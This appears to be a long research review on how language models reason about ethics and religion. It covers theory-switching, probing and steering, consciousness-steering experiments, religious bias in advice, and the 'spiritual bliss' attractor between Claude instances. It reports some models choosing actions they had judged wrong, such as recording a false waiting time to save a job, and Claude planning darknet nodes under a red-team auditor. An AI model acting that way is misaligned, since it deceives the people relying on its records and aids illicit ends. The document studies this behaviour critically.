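Many of these switches may be slight. The leading theory at a step typically received about 35 points, compared with 20 for each theory in an even split, so a small change of emphasis could put another theory in the lead. The prompt also encouraged switching by telling the models to consider several perspectives at the third step, where all three models moved towards utilitarianism.

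Switching theories is not a sign that the reasons are unfaithful. A person weighing the deathbed lie might consider the relative's right to the truth, then her pain, and rely on both. Huang and colleagues report low scores for "framework faithfulness", but these scores are based on a language model's rating of whether each switch is justified and don't measure whether the reasons produced the verdict. Human annotators, by contrast, considered 94.4 percent of the switches they reviewed logically justified.

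Another of their experiments does change the reasoning. Six OpenAI models agreed with the benchmark answers 60.8 percent of the time when they reasoned in steps and could use any theory. Agreement fell to 53.4 percent when they had to use one theory throughout, and was about 54 percent when they didn't reason in set steps. The kind of reasoning therefore affects the answers. But this doesn't show that switching between theories helps, because the 53.4 percent is an average over all five theories, some of which may match the benchmark poorly.

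### Reading and steering the theories

Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict the mix of theories at each step from the activations of the two open models. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama, where their error was 22.2 percent lower than that of a baseline that used only the typical mix for each step, and at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, where it was 16.8 percent lower. But probes at 26 layers in Llama and 14 in Qwen did almost as well, so the information is spread widely through both networks. The activations came from the last token of each finished step, so the probes may have detected what the model had just written rather than what led the model to write it.

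The steering vector was the difference between average activations for answers that kept to one theory and answers that switched. Before steering, consistent answers were slightly more accurate than switching ones in both models. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but in Llama consistent answers went from 1.3 points more accurate to 0.2 points less accurate. These small changes are hard to interpret because the steered models ran in a compressed form and the unsteered ones did not.

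Huang and colleagues also estimate that steering could reduce switching by 6.7 percent in Llama and 8.9 percent in Qwen, figures they describe as upper bounds. They obtained these estimates by adding the direction to stored activations and running the probe again, without generating new text. The estimates are therefore not evidence that steering makes a model's written reasoning more consistent.

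A small persuasion experiment gives a better idea of how firmly the reasons support the verdicts. The researchers challenged 40 answers with three kinds of persuasive message each. Models changed or modified their position in 88.3 percent of challenges to answers that had switched theories and 68.3 percent of challenges to consistent ones. This difference is less certain than the reported significance test suggests, because the test appears to treat three challenges to the same answer as independent. Appeals to authority succeeded against 95 percent of the consistent answers and all of the others.

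### Reminders and deliberation before acting

There is also evidence that moral text can improve a model's behavior. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes an experiment inspired by a meeting with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. They had discussed how a mentor can serve as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments.

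Claude called the tool just before consequential actions and often noted its own conflict of interest. With the tool built into its decision process, Claude had "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several of Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic gives no figures and says it is still working out how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

A third possibility is that the presence of an ethics tool is a cue to the model that its ethics matter in this situation or are being tested. Anthropic found that adding tool definitions to safety training exercises and varying their instructions substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents, even though the tools were no help with the requests. That was an effect of training, so it may not apply to a tool that Claude first encounters during a task. Still, a good control would be a tool that Claude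 could call in the same way but that returns a neutral message of the same length.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, ran a similar control on two small open models. Each model judged a situation as an observer and, in a separate conversation, chose an action as a participant. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can save her job by recording an average waiting time of 29 minutes instead of the true 38. OLMo-3 judged that recording the true figure was right, but recorded the false one in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that most tempted it, OLMo-3 usually chose an action it had judged wrong.

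Before acting, the models either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation without evaluating it, with the same length limit. Compared with restating, moral reasoning reduced the probability of the wrongful action by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35 points in Llama-3.1. The models could pause in both conditions, so pausing alone cannot explain the difference. In OLMo-3, adding one sentence to the restatement that named the relevant moral norm reduced the probability by 2.5 points, about a third of the full effect, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 64 percent. If Claude works similarly, both the reminder and the reflection may contribute to the effect of Anthropic's tool.

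Cutting the reasoning short also affected some decisions. OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8 percent of runs, so Reblitz-Richardson let it continue for up to four times as long in 16 scenarios. The decision changed in four of them, though not always for the better.

In nearly all of these scenarios, the action that followed the norm was also the less harmful one. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had Claude and GPT write more scenarios and kept 264 in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present. Reasoning about the stakes made both OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 less likely to break the rule to protect that person. OLMo-3 moved towards simply following the rule, while Llama-3.1 mostly moved towards contacting the person who could approve an exception, which would not prevent the harm in time. The written reasoning influenced the models' actions, but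 it moved them towards the stated rule even when the rule led to harm. A reminder that lying is wrong could similarly make an assistant more honest with the dying relative without making it more responsive to what she had asked for.

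## Where professions of religious belief come from

When an assistant writes that there is a God, or that it has no faith of its own, the prompt usually contains nothing that could settle the matter, whereas a prompt that leads it to call a lie wrong at least contains the facts of the case. The religious statement has to come from the model's original training text, later training in how to describe itself, or the character it is portraying. How much each source matters probably depends on the kind of religious statement.

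### Reciting, arguing and asserting

A model asked for a religious view of the deathbed lie might recite doctrine, reporting that Augustine condemned every lie. If told to play a Jesuit, it might argue within a tradition, saying that the duty to comfort the dying leaves room for a tactful silence. Or it might assert a belief, writing in its default voice, "I believe God wants us to tell the truth." People can do any of these without the others. For example, a historian can recite a creed and a debater can defend it without either of them believing it.

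A model can recite the form of a doctrine without its content. According to its documentation, *scholastic llm sft v2*, a model fine-tuned on the Catholic Catechism, Aquinas and Augustine, confidently cites invented paragraph numbers from the Catechism. There is little evidence from inside models about how they recite doctrine. Yu and colleagues found a feature for Christian education near a model's Sanctity direction, and Dasdan and colleagues used a tool that found a group of Bible-related neurons active on a trolley problem. Both results show that religious content is present in the activations, but neither team tested whether it produces doctrinal statements.

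So far, researchers have mostly used behavioural tests to study how models argue within a religious tradition. The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), from ZeMKI at the University of Bremen, contains 960 answers to a religious question, written by four models in the voices of six Christian and six Muslim characters. *JaleesBench* (2026) presents assistants with everyday situations written in the first person, each based on a chapter of a classic Islamic work on virtue, and evaluates their advice against that chapter's proof texts. The closest evidence from inside a model is Lu and colleagues' map of roles, in which prophets and hermits are far from the default Assistant. The map shows what kind of speaker a model is portraying, but not how the model reasons from a premise about God to a conclusion about lying.

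For asserted belief, researchers have intervened directly.

### A direction for claiming to be conscious

Developers train assistants not to claim that they are conscious. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, asked whether training a model to deny its own consciousness also reduces the religious belief it professes. They asked because people who readily see minds in animals and objects also tend to hold spiritual beliefs, and believing in a god usually involves attributing a mind to something unseen.

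They used the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They built what they call a consciousness vector from 2,472 prompts with responses that either affirmed or denied being conscious. The vector is the difference-in-means direction between the two kinds of response. One affirming response is that there is something it is like to think through a difficult prompt. A typical denial begins "As a large language model I am not sentient."

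The researchers steered each model along this vector at one layer and at every token. The coefficient was 2.5 for Llama, 32 for the smaller Gemma and 144 for the larger one, partly because the models' activations differ greatly in size. They considered only settings where the vector separated affirmations from denials in 624 further examples with at least 95 percent accuracy, and where steering raised the model's claims to have a mind by 2 to 7 points out of 10. Among these, they favoured settings with larger effects, as long as scores on a general-knowledge test stayed within four points of normal.

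The method therefore guaranteed a large rise in claims to consciousness, so the effects on other answers are more informative. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Answers about | Scale | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own mind | 0 to 10 | 2.17 | 7.04 |
| Belief in God | 1 to 6 | 4.58 | 5.01 |
| Supernatural things, such as ghosts | 0 to 3 | 1.20 | 2.11 |
| Life after death | −1 (no) to 1 (yes) | −0.73 | 0.53 |

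The question about life after death has only two answers, so the scores correspond to a "yes" about 14 percent of the time before steering and 77 percent after. Removing the direction associated with refusal moved answers the same way, but generally by less.

Steering changed belief in God least, and the effect varied by model. The average score stayed at 5.00 in Gemma-2-2B, rose from 4.13 to 4.41 in Llama, and rose from 4.55 to 5.48 in Gemma-2-9B, which accounts for most of the overall rise. The supernatural scores rose in all three models.

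The paper's abstract also claims that these shifts leave theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think and want, unimpaired. For steering, this is only partly true. On one test, accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points from 78.6 percent, which could be chance. On another, which asks where characters think an object is after several people have moved it and talked about it, accuracy fell by 6.8 points from 40.5 percent, which is very unlikely to be chance. A note to the supplementary results mentions this exception.

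### More belief or more agreement

The vector is built from yes and no answers to a question about the model's mind, so it might contain a general tendency to agree. In that case, steering could raise belief in ghosts without involving consciousness.

The 13 supernatural items give some reason to suspect this. Before steering, the models' average ratings ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. Adding the reported changes puts every item between 2.05 and 2.16, where 2 means "probably does exist". Someone who came to believe in a spiritual world would presumably still find some of these more likely than others.

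Answers about minds converge in the same way. Kim and colleagues asked the models to what extent various things have intentions, emotions or free will. In 2023, they had asked 500 people in the United States the same questions, except the ones about humans.

| Mind attributed to | Unsteered models | Steered models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
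| Natural things, such as mountains | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology, such as cars | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | |

The steered models rated the minds of cars and mountains almost as highly as those of humans. The researchers treat the stable human score as a sign that steering is selective, but that score was already at 7, so it would also have stayed stable if steering drew every answer towards 7.

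Other results are evidence against a tendency to agree with everything. In one test, the model judges whether factual statements about a story are true or false. A model that called every statement true would get the false ones wrong, yet steering changed accuracy by only half a point. Some survey questions are also worded negatively, such as whether the respondent sometimes feels "no good at all". On average, steering brought answers about feelings and hope closer to people's answers, which would be unlikely if the model also agreed with every gloomy statement. Results for the negatively worded questions alone would be better evidence than these averages.

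A narrower explanation fits all of this better. Steering may make a model affirm disputable claims, or claims that assistants normally answer with a disclaimer, without changing its answers about plain facts. Researchers could test this by steering the models and asking about physical properties that things obviously lack, such as whether a television has a circulatory system. They could also repeat the surveys with random vectors of the same length, a control the paper doesn't report.

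Steering may also lead a model to profess religious belief by changing the character it portrays. The denials used to build the vector are in the stock language of an AI assistant, so adding the vector may simply move the model away from that character and towards a human one, as Lu and colleagues' steering did with Qwen. Kim and colleagues' survey asks about bar mitzvahs, shrines at home and how often the respondent attended services at the age of 11 or 12. A model can answer such questions as a person would only by portraying a person, and a randomly chosen American would probably believe in God. Comparing the consciousness vector with the assistant axis in the same model would show how much they overlap.

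Kim and colleagues accept that they have not shown that claims to consciousness cause the changes in the other answers. They write that showing this would require controlling for other effects of safety training.

### Two measurements of belief in God

On the scale from 1 to 6, the unsteered models seem fairly religious. Their average of 4.58 is well above the midpoint of 3.5. In a separate part of the study, however, Kim and colleagues put belief in God on a scale from −1 to 1, and there the unsteered average is 0.03, almost exactly neutral. Converting the earlier figure to this scale gives

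(4.58 − 3.5) / 2.5 = 0.43

so the two results really do differ.

The most likely cause is how the researchers asked the question. To get the higher figure, they had the models reason step by step before choosing an answer. To get the neutral one, they told the models they could decline by picking the neutral option, then read the probabilities of the possible answers directly. An assistant trained to avoid taking sides on religion might well pick that option.

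The questions may also have differed. The main text describes six possible answers, from not believing in God to knowing that God exists. The supplement lists four, about whether the respondent believes now and whether they used to, and describes converting them to a scale from 0 to 10. An average of 4.58 is impossible on a four-point scale, and another table gives the starting average as 4.50. Until the researchers explain these discrepancies, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. On the common scale, steering raised belief by 0.17 in one measurement and 0.49 in the other.

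### Whether anything was restored

Saying that a belief was restored implies that it was there before, but Kim and colleagues surveyed only post-trained models, so they did not measure what the models professed before post-training. They explain that they had no access to the pretrained Gemma weights, although Raimondi and colleagues had already compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Base models are awkward to survey, but they would usually fill in a questionnaire if the prompt included a few completed ones.

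"Restores" could instead mean that the answers return to what is normal for people. The mind-attribution results go against this reading for everything except animals. Before steering, the models' averages for chatbots, nature and technology were within 0.2 points of the human averages, and steering moved them more than four points away from those averages.

The case for more human answers rests on 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. For each question, the researchers measured the distance between the human answers and the model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

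D = sum over answers of p(human) × ln [p(human) / p(model)]

which is zero when the two match. Steering reduced the average distance by 0.83, and answers moved closer to people's in all five areas the researchers examined, including religion.

This measure heavily penalises a model for putting almost no probability on an answer that some people give. If 80 percent of people say yes, a model that says yes 99 percent of the time has a distance of 0.43, while one that says yes half the time has a distance of only 0.19. The second model counts as more human, although the first gives the majority's answer. Steering could therefore look like a return to human beliefs partly because it makes a model less certain. Lower certainty cannot fully explain the result, since the answers on life after death changed from mostly no to mostly yes, but its possible effect is a reason to ask for the average answers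 as well as the distances.

### How post-training tilts the directions

Kim and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, in the study's only analysis of a model before post-training. They built a mind-attribution direction by taking activations for statements that robots, animals and other things have minds and subtracting activations for statements that they lack them. Their safety direction points from complying with harmful requests to refusing them. The angle between the two directions, averaged over the layers, was 100 degrees in the base model and 110 degrees after post-training.

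At 90 degrees, moving along one direction would cause no movement along the other. At 110 degrees, a step of length one towards attributing minds is also a step of 0.34 away from refusal, compared with 0.17 at 100 degrees. The researchers conclude that safety training makes the model represent attributing a mind as if it were complying with a harmful request. The angle between the safety direction and the consciousness vector also widened, from 94 to 100 degrees, while the angle between the safety direction and a theory-of-mind direction stayed at 86 degrees.

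To test whether simply mentioning robots and chatbots produced this change, the researchers built a placebo direction from statements about the same subjects' physical or practical properties, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed. Its relation to the safety direction did not change detectably. The placebo also seems to contrast affirming with denying, so the test should also have detected a change in how the model represents denial in general. But the placebo statements are uncontroversial, whereas those about minds are disputed. Testing disputed claims unrelated to minds would show whether this difference explains the result.

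These measurements show a modest change. Pretraining had already left the two directions slightly opposed, and post-training increased that opposition. The result comes from one model, and the significance tests overstate its certainty because they wrongly treat the model's 32 layers as independent.

The angles also suggest that steering did more than weaken the safety direction. At the layer used for steering in Llama, the cosine between the consciousness vector and the safety direction was −0.15, so only about 2 percent of the consciousness vector's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the safety direction. The rest of the vector must account for much of the change in the answers, and it could concern consciousness, agreement, human speakers or a mixture of all three.

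### What training text contributes

Professions of religious belief draw on associations that models learn in pretraining. In 2021, Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3 mentioned violence in 66 percent of its continuations of a prompt about Muslims, compared with 5 to 15 percent for other religious groups, as summarized in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-3 had no assistant training, so the association must have come from its pretraining text. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) found a gentler stereotype in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which attributed compassion to Buddhists thousands of times and to members of five other religious groups at most a few hundred times each.

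A model can learn associations with religions from text without acquiring a religious outlook. *Measuring Spiritual Values and Bias of Large Language Models* (2024) tried to measure models' religious outlook with questionnaires. It placed only one model in its least religious category, "Solidly Secular", and found the others generally neutral or inclined to religion. The paper attributes this to religious content in pretraining text. That is plausible, but several of the models, such as Vicuna, had also been trained as assistants, so their scores reflect both stages of training.

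*Six Llamas* (April 2026) tests the effect of religious text more directly, by fine-tuning versions of one model on the scriptures of five religions and comparing their responses to 17 ethical prompts. With so few prompts, only large differences between versions can be distinguished from chance. For example, if scripture changed a model's verdict on 5 of the 17, the rate over similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 56 percent. Comparing the five religions with one another is harder still, because more comparisons produce more differences by chance.

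A small set can still be useful for finding striking cases to study further. Each version should answer each prompt many times. A version trained on old secular books would also help, because scripture differs from ordinary text in age and style as well as religious content. A model that starts writing "thou shalt not" might have learned the diction without changing its verdicts. Three people who worked on *Six Llamas* also worked on the neuron study by Dasdan and colleagues. Applying that study's methods to models before and after training on scripture could show which religious features become more active, and interventions could then test whether those features change the verdict.

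Scripture states doctrine, so a model trained on it might learn to recite that doctrine without becoming more likely to assert it. *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters*, a personal project by AtakanTekparmak, avoids this by leaving out the doctrine. It consists of 27 fine-tuned variants of a small Qwen model, each trained on about 90 first-person examples of how a devout person eats, dresses, prays, handles money or behaves. The examples state no values and never name the religion. If such a model began to profess the religion's beliefs, it would have generalized from the habits to a believer's persona, much as GPT-4o seems to have generalized from bad car advice to a criminal's.

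### Advice on changing religion

A model that professes no religion can still favour some religions in its advice. Israelsen and colleagues had a simulated user tell 20 models about having belonged to one religious group for life and feeling drawn to another. They used 14 groups, counting atheists and agnostics, and every ordered pair, which makes 14 × 13 = 182 conversions. GPT 5.4 rated each reply from 1, strongly discouraging, to 7, strongly encouraging. For each group they computed

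preference = mean rating for joining − mean rating for leaving

A model that encouraged or discouraged every conversion equally would score zero for every group.

On average, the models favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. Some replies called the conversion brave and others urged the user not to rush, though the models never openly advocated converting. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions in general, while the rest tended to encourage them. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the question.

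A single internal setting for religious belief would not easily explain this. Such a setting might make a model favour every religion over atheism, but it would not put Jehovah's Witnesses near the atheists and Catholics at the other end. The models must be using information about particular groups. Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias because some of that information may be relevant to the advice, since religions differ in how they receive converts and in what members lose by leaving.

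Ratings also differ between models. Buddhism's average rating is nearly neutral, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others strongly disfavoured it. Differences between models, including in how they treat particular religions, account for about 36 percent of the variation in ratings. Israelsen and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training plays a crucial role. Post-training may play that role, but developers also use different pretraining text, and comparing finished models cannot separate their effects. Asking the same questions of base and post-trained versions of one open model would be a better test.

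The ratings seem sound overall. Six people rated 28 of the replies, and their consensus agreed closely with GPT 5.4's scores, except on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often suggested combining the old faith with the new. People rated these replies as encouraging the conversion, while GPT 5.4 tended to rate them as discouraging it because the user would keep the old beliefs.

Models also show favouritism when simulating religious debates. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes work by Demidova and colleagues (2024) in which models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often, whether the prompt was in Arabic, English or Russian. However, a model could argue fairly for every character and still choose the winner unfairly.

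### Religion's absence from everyday advice

Assistants seldom bring up religion when users don't. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, gave 27 models 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty. On average, 8.4% of answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. When asked what to do after a year of mistakes, for example, GPT-5.4 suggested sorting them into groups and apologising to the people affected. It listed a spiritual adviser among the people who might help if the mistakes involved serious harm, but did not mention repentance or confession.

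The true rate for everyday questions is probably higher. The researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 where models fell furthest short of what people expected. A language model had also selected many of the original questions as ones where a good answer would probably involve religion. The benchmark therefore shows that large gaps exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

Expectations came from a survey of 1,125 American adults, who on average said that an answer would "maybe" refer to religion. The survey asked them to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, and they might expect a friend to suggest prayer but find it odd from a chatbot. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that a user wants them. This is a more modest aim than mentioning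 religion as often as people do.

Israelsen's and Wingate's teams both belong to a consortium of faith-based and research universities that wants AI to represent religion accurately. Their methods are open enough for others to check. The Wingate paper needs checking because its results section lists grief and happiness among the subjects where models mention religion most, while its discussion lists them among those where models mention it least. The discussion's claim that models treat religion as philosophy rather than practical help depends on which section is right.

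Models know a great deal about religion but seldom use that knowledge. Wingate and colleagues found almost nothing about religion in the published principles of OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggest that the low rate is a side effect of training that rewards secular, therapeutic advice. Lu and colleagues' map fits that idea, since it places the default Assistant close to consultants and reviewers. Grok 4.20 is the exception in both studies, as it has the strongest preferences between religions and mentions religion unusually often. Wingate and colleagues wonder whether this is because its training data includes posts from X or because it is just less cautious.

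A lack of professed belief would be a poor explanation, since a hospital social worker with no faith can still ask whether a patient would like to see a chaplain. Researchers could test this by giving the 150 questions to Kim and colleagues' steered models. If those models professed more belief but mentioned clergy and prayer no more often, asserting a belief and drawing on a tradition would depend at least partly on different computations. If they also mentioned clergy and prayer more often, a vector built without religious examples would be affecting both, which would strengthen the case for a change of speaker.

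## Why two copies of a model drift into spiritual language

Models sometimes write in a religious style when nobody has raised the subject. In the best-known example, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances, left to talk to each other, tended to end up exchanging mantras and blessings or falling silent. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points.

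### What Anthropic reported

In tests described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote spiritual or poetic messages. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. In one late exchange, an instance wrote "Namaste" and the other answered with a line about perfect stillness.

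Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one, 54 times on average. Some averages are misleading. The spiral emoji appeared about 3,000 times in total, an average of 15 per conversation, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation.

Some later accounts overstate the result. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) says that over 90 percent of conversations went through the whole sequence, and the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the figure at about 100 percent. Anthropic gave its figure of 90 to 100 percent for discussions of consciousness, and wrote only that "most" conversations had turned to spiritual themes by turn 30.

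The Claude instances almost never mentioned supernatural beings. They borrowed from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions to express ideas that Anthropic describes as irreligious, so the transcripts are poor evidence that Claude professes belief in a god.

The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions in automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role. In one test, where an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning darknet nodes and untraceable payments and ended with verses about a gateless gate. In a related test in the same system card, the auditor was based on Claude. If the auditor in these tests was too, they were also conversations between two Claudes, and we can infer little from the 13 percent about conversations with people.

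Anthropic wrote that it had not intentionally trained Claude to do any of this.

### Whether later models still do it

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its *System Card* on Claude Mythos Preview (2026), running 200 conversations for each of several models. The bliss ending occurred in 32 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended 66 and 57 percent of their conversations, respectively, by exchanging single emoji. In 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances remained coherent but repeatedly discussed their inability to stop talking. The opening topics also changed, with consciousness the main topic in 72 percent of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5 percent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

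The 32 percent is not directly comparable with the "most" reported in 2025 because Anthropic changed how it described the bliss ending. The earlier description included silence. In the later analysis, Anthropic defined the ending as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and listed exchanges of blank messages as a separate ending.

Definitions may also explain why *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) conflicts with Anthropic's results. The study ran five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign stretches of each conversation to one of six phases. Sonnet 4.5's own conversations reached the last two phases, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", within 30 messages and stayed there, so conversation length cannot explain why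 Anthropic found no bliss endings in models of that generation. But the prompts differed, and Sonnet 4.5 might have labelled an exchange of emoji "symbolic compression" when Anthropic would have put it in another category.

The drift is not limited to Claude. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B also reached the last two phases, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

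It is unclear why the drift into spiritual language faded in Claude. Anthropic mentions elsewhere in the 2026 card that Opus 4.5 was the first model whose training relied heavily on Claude's constitution, a document describing how it wants Claude to behave, and that it had also greatly improved its character training. The timing fits, but much else changed between generations. In its automated tests, Anthropic found less unprompted prayer and fewer mantras in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It considers this good for the model's general behaviour, but worries that training may have suppressed expressions that matter for the model's welfare. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, has no section on conversations between copies.

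### A small bias amplified by feedback

The most popular explanation comes from Scott Alexander's post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compares the conversations to an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce the result, and so on hundreds of times. Each version was slightly distorted in the same direction, and the people in the picture ended up as monstrous racial caricatures. Alexander suggests that Claude has a similarly slight bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss, and that when two copies talk to each other, each reply adds to the bias in the previous message.

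A simple formula illustrates the idea. It is not fitted to any data. Let x(n) be the spiritual tilt of Claude's nth reply, measured in units of the ordinary variation between replies, and start with no tilt at all:

x(n+1) = r·x(n) + b

The bias b is the tilt Claude adds to each reply unprompted, set here to 0.1. The feedback r is how much of the tilt in one reply carries over into Claude's next reply, after the partner has answered. The table shows the tilt for four values of r.

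| Feedback r | 1st reply | 5th reply | 10th reply | 30th reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.59 | 16.4 |

When r is below 1, the tilt settles at b/(1 − r). With b = 0.1, that is 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14 for a partner who damps the tilt (r = 0.3) and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for r = 0.8. When r is above 1, the tilt grows without limit.

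In every row, the first reply has a tilt of 0.1, a tenth of the ordinary variation. Nobody would notice this in a single reply, and a researcher would need more than a thousand replies to detect it reliably. By the thirtieth reply, the tilt is still hard to see if the feedback r is 0.3, but it is 16 times the ordinary variation if r is 1.1. A small bias can therefore explain the conversations only if the feedback is close to or above 1, and Alexander gives no independent evidence that it is.

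Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, who work on safety and model welfare at Anthropic, discussed this account in the interview *Claude Finds God* (July 2025). Bowman said it "feels about right". In his view, fine-tuning teaches models to make conversations warmer and more open-hearted, and fifty rounds of this lead to mantras. Fish was surprised that two copies nearly always went to the same extreme, though not that they went to one. He speculated that many tendencies are present and this one is slightly stronger.

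Under this formula, a tendency with only slightly stronger feedback than the others could soon dominate. If another tendency has the same bias of 0.1 but a feedback of 1.2 instead of 1.1, its tilt at the thirtieth reply is 118, seven times as large.

The formula explains the order of events less well. Its tilt only rises or levels off, so something else must cause the conversations to move from philosophy to gratitude to manic joy and then grow quiet. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, made this objection, and Fish agreed that simple reinforcement of the first theme should have produced ever deeper philosophy.

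### A warm character with nothing left to do

Alexander attributes the bias to Claude's character. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and Alexander writes that the kind of person who best fits that description is "kind of a hippie". This explanation applies the persona selection hypothesis to conversation.

The character could also produce the drift without much amplification. Bowman observed that when two instances discuss any subject, they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and only then move towards bliss. On this view, a warm character writes spiritual language when it has nothing left to talk about and cannot leave. If so, either giving the instances a new task at each lull or allowing them to leave should prevent the drift.

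In some conversations, Anthropic allowed the instances to leave. They typically did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but without reaching mantras or silence. Mythos Preview's circular goodbyes also fit this explanation, because they occur when both speakers have finished but neither can end the conversation. But they show that running out of things to do does not have to produce spirituality, so the spirituality must depend on the model's character.

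Lopez-Sola and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the conversations change more than the style of the messages. They placed finished conversations in models' contexts and then surveyed the models about the nature of the world. The models agreed less often that the world works mechanistically, and more often that nature is conscious, than they did without those conversations. They also responded safely more often to harmful scientific requests. A change of character would explain these results, but a long, calm conversation on any topic may be enough to produce them. Conversations that did not end in bliss had some of the same effects, and on DeepSeek V4 Flash even a dialogue about arithmetic made harmful answers less frequent.

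### Text that settles into repetition

The quiet endings may have a more mechanical cause. If the last ten messages each consist of a single emoji, another emoji is a very likely continuation. Ko and Geiping describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which models repeatedly paraphrased a text until they were alternating between two versions. Wang's group attributed the loop to next-token prediction reinforcing itself.

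If this explanation is right, conversations should become less varied whatever their subject, and should then be hard to interrupt. The later Claude models support the first prediction, since Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 no longer end in bliss but still end in single emoji. The conversation with 2,725 spirals looks like the same process. But repetition cannot explain why the earlier models arrived at spirals and Sanskrit in particular, or why they had long and varied discussions first. Feedback or character has to explain both, and repetition may then explain the final silence.

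### A preference for the state

Another possibility is that Claude steers towards bliss because it prefers that state. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts and asked for its interpretation, it described them as joyous, if it had any experiences, and concluded that such conversations should continue.

Claude's description of the state as joyous is weak evidence that it prefers that state, because it would probably describe many pleasant conversations that way, and describing a state favourably is different from acting to reach it. If a preference drove the drift, instances that could leave should have stayed for the bliss, but they generally left before it began. Fish suggested that the models may not want to reach this state and may do so only because the conversation continues. He also pointed out that most people do not pursue blissful states even though others claim to have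 reached them. An instance might also leave early because it does not foresee what would follow. A better test would interrupt the conversation at the start of the spiritual phase and offer the instances a choice between continuing and an equally open-ended alternative. If they repeatedly chose to continue, and returned to the theme after an interruption, the preference explanation would deserve more attention.

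### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of the feedback explanation is to change Claude's partner. The feedback r is the factor by which the partner scales Claude's tilt, multiplied by the factor by which Claude scales the tilt it gets back. Suppose Claude's factor is 1.2. If the partner is another Claude, r = 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 and the tilt keeps growing. If the partner is matter-of-fact and returns only a quarter of the tilt, r = 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 and the tilt settles at 0.14. If Claude still became mystical with such a partner, feedback would not be the main cause.

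Ko and Geiping ran a changed-partner experiment, though on debates about controversial topics rather than open-ended conversations. They converted each reply into 384 numbers with a separate text encoder, so that similar texts were close together. After 20 turns, copies of the same model ended in a region characteristic of that model, even when they had no side to defend. The researchers then paired different models and measured

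pull on A = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

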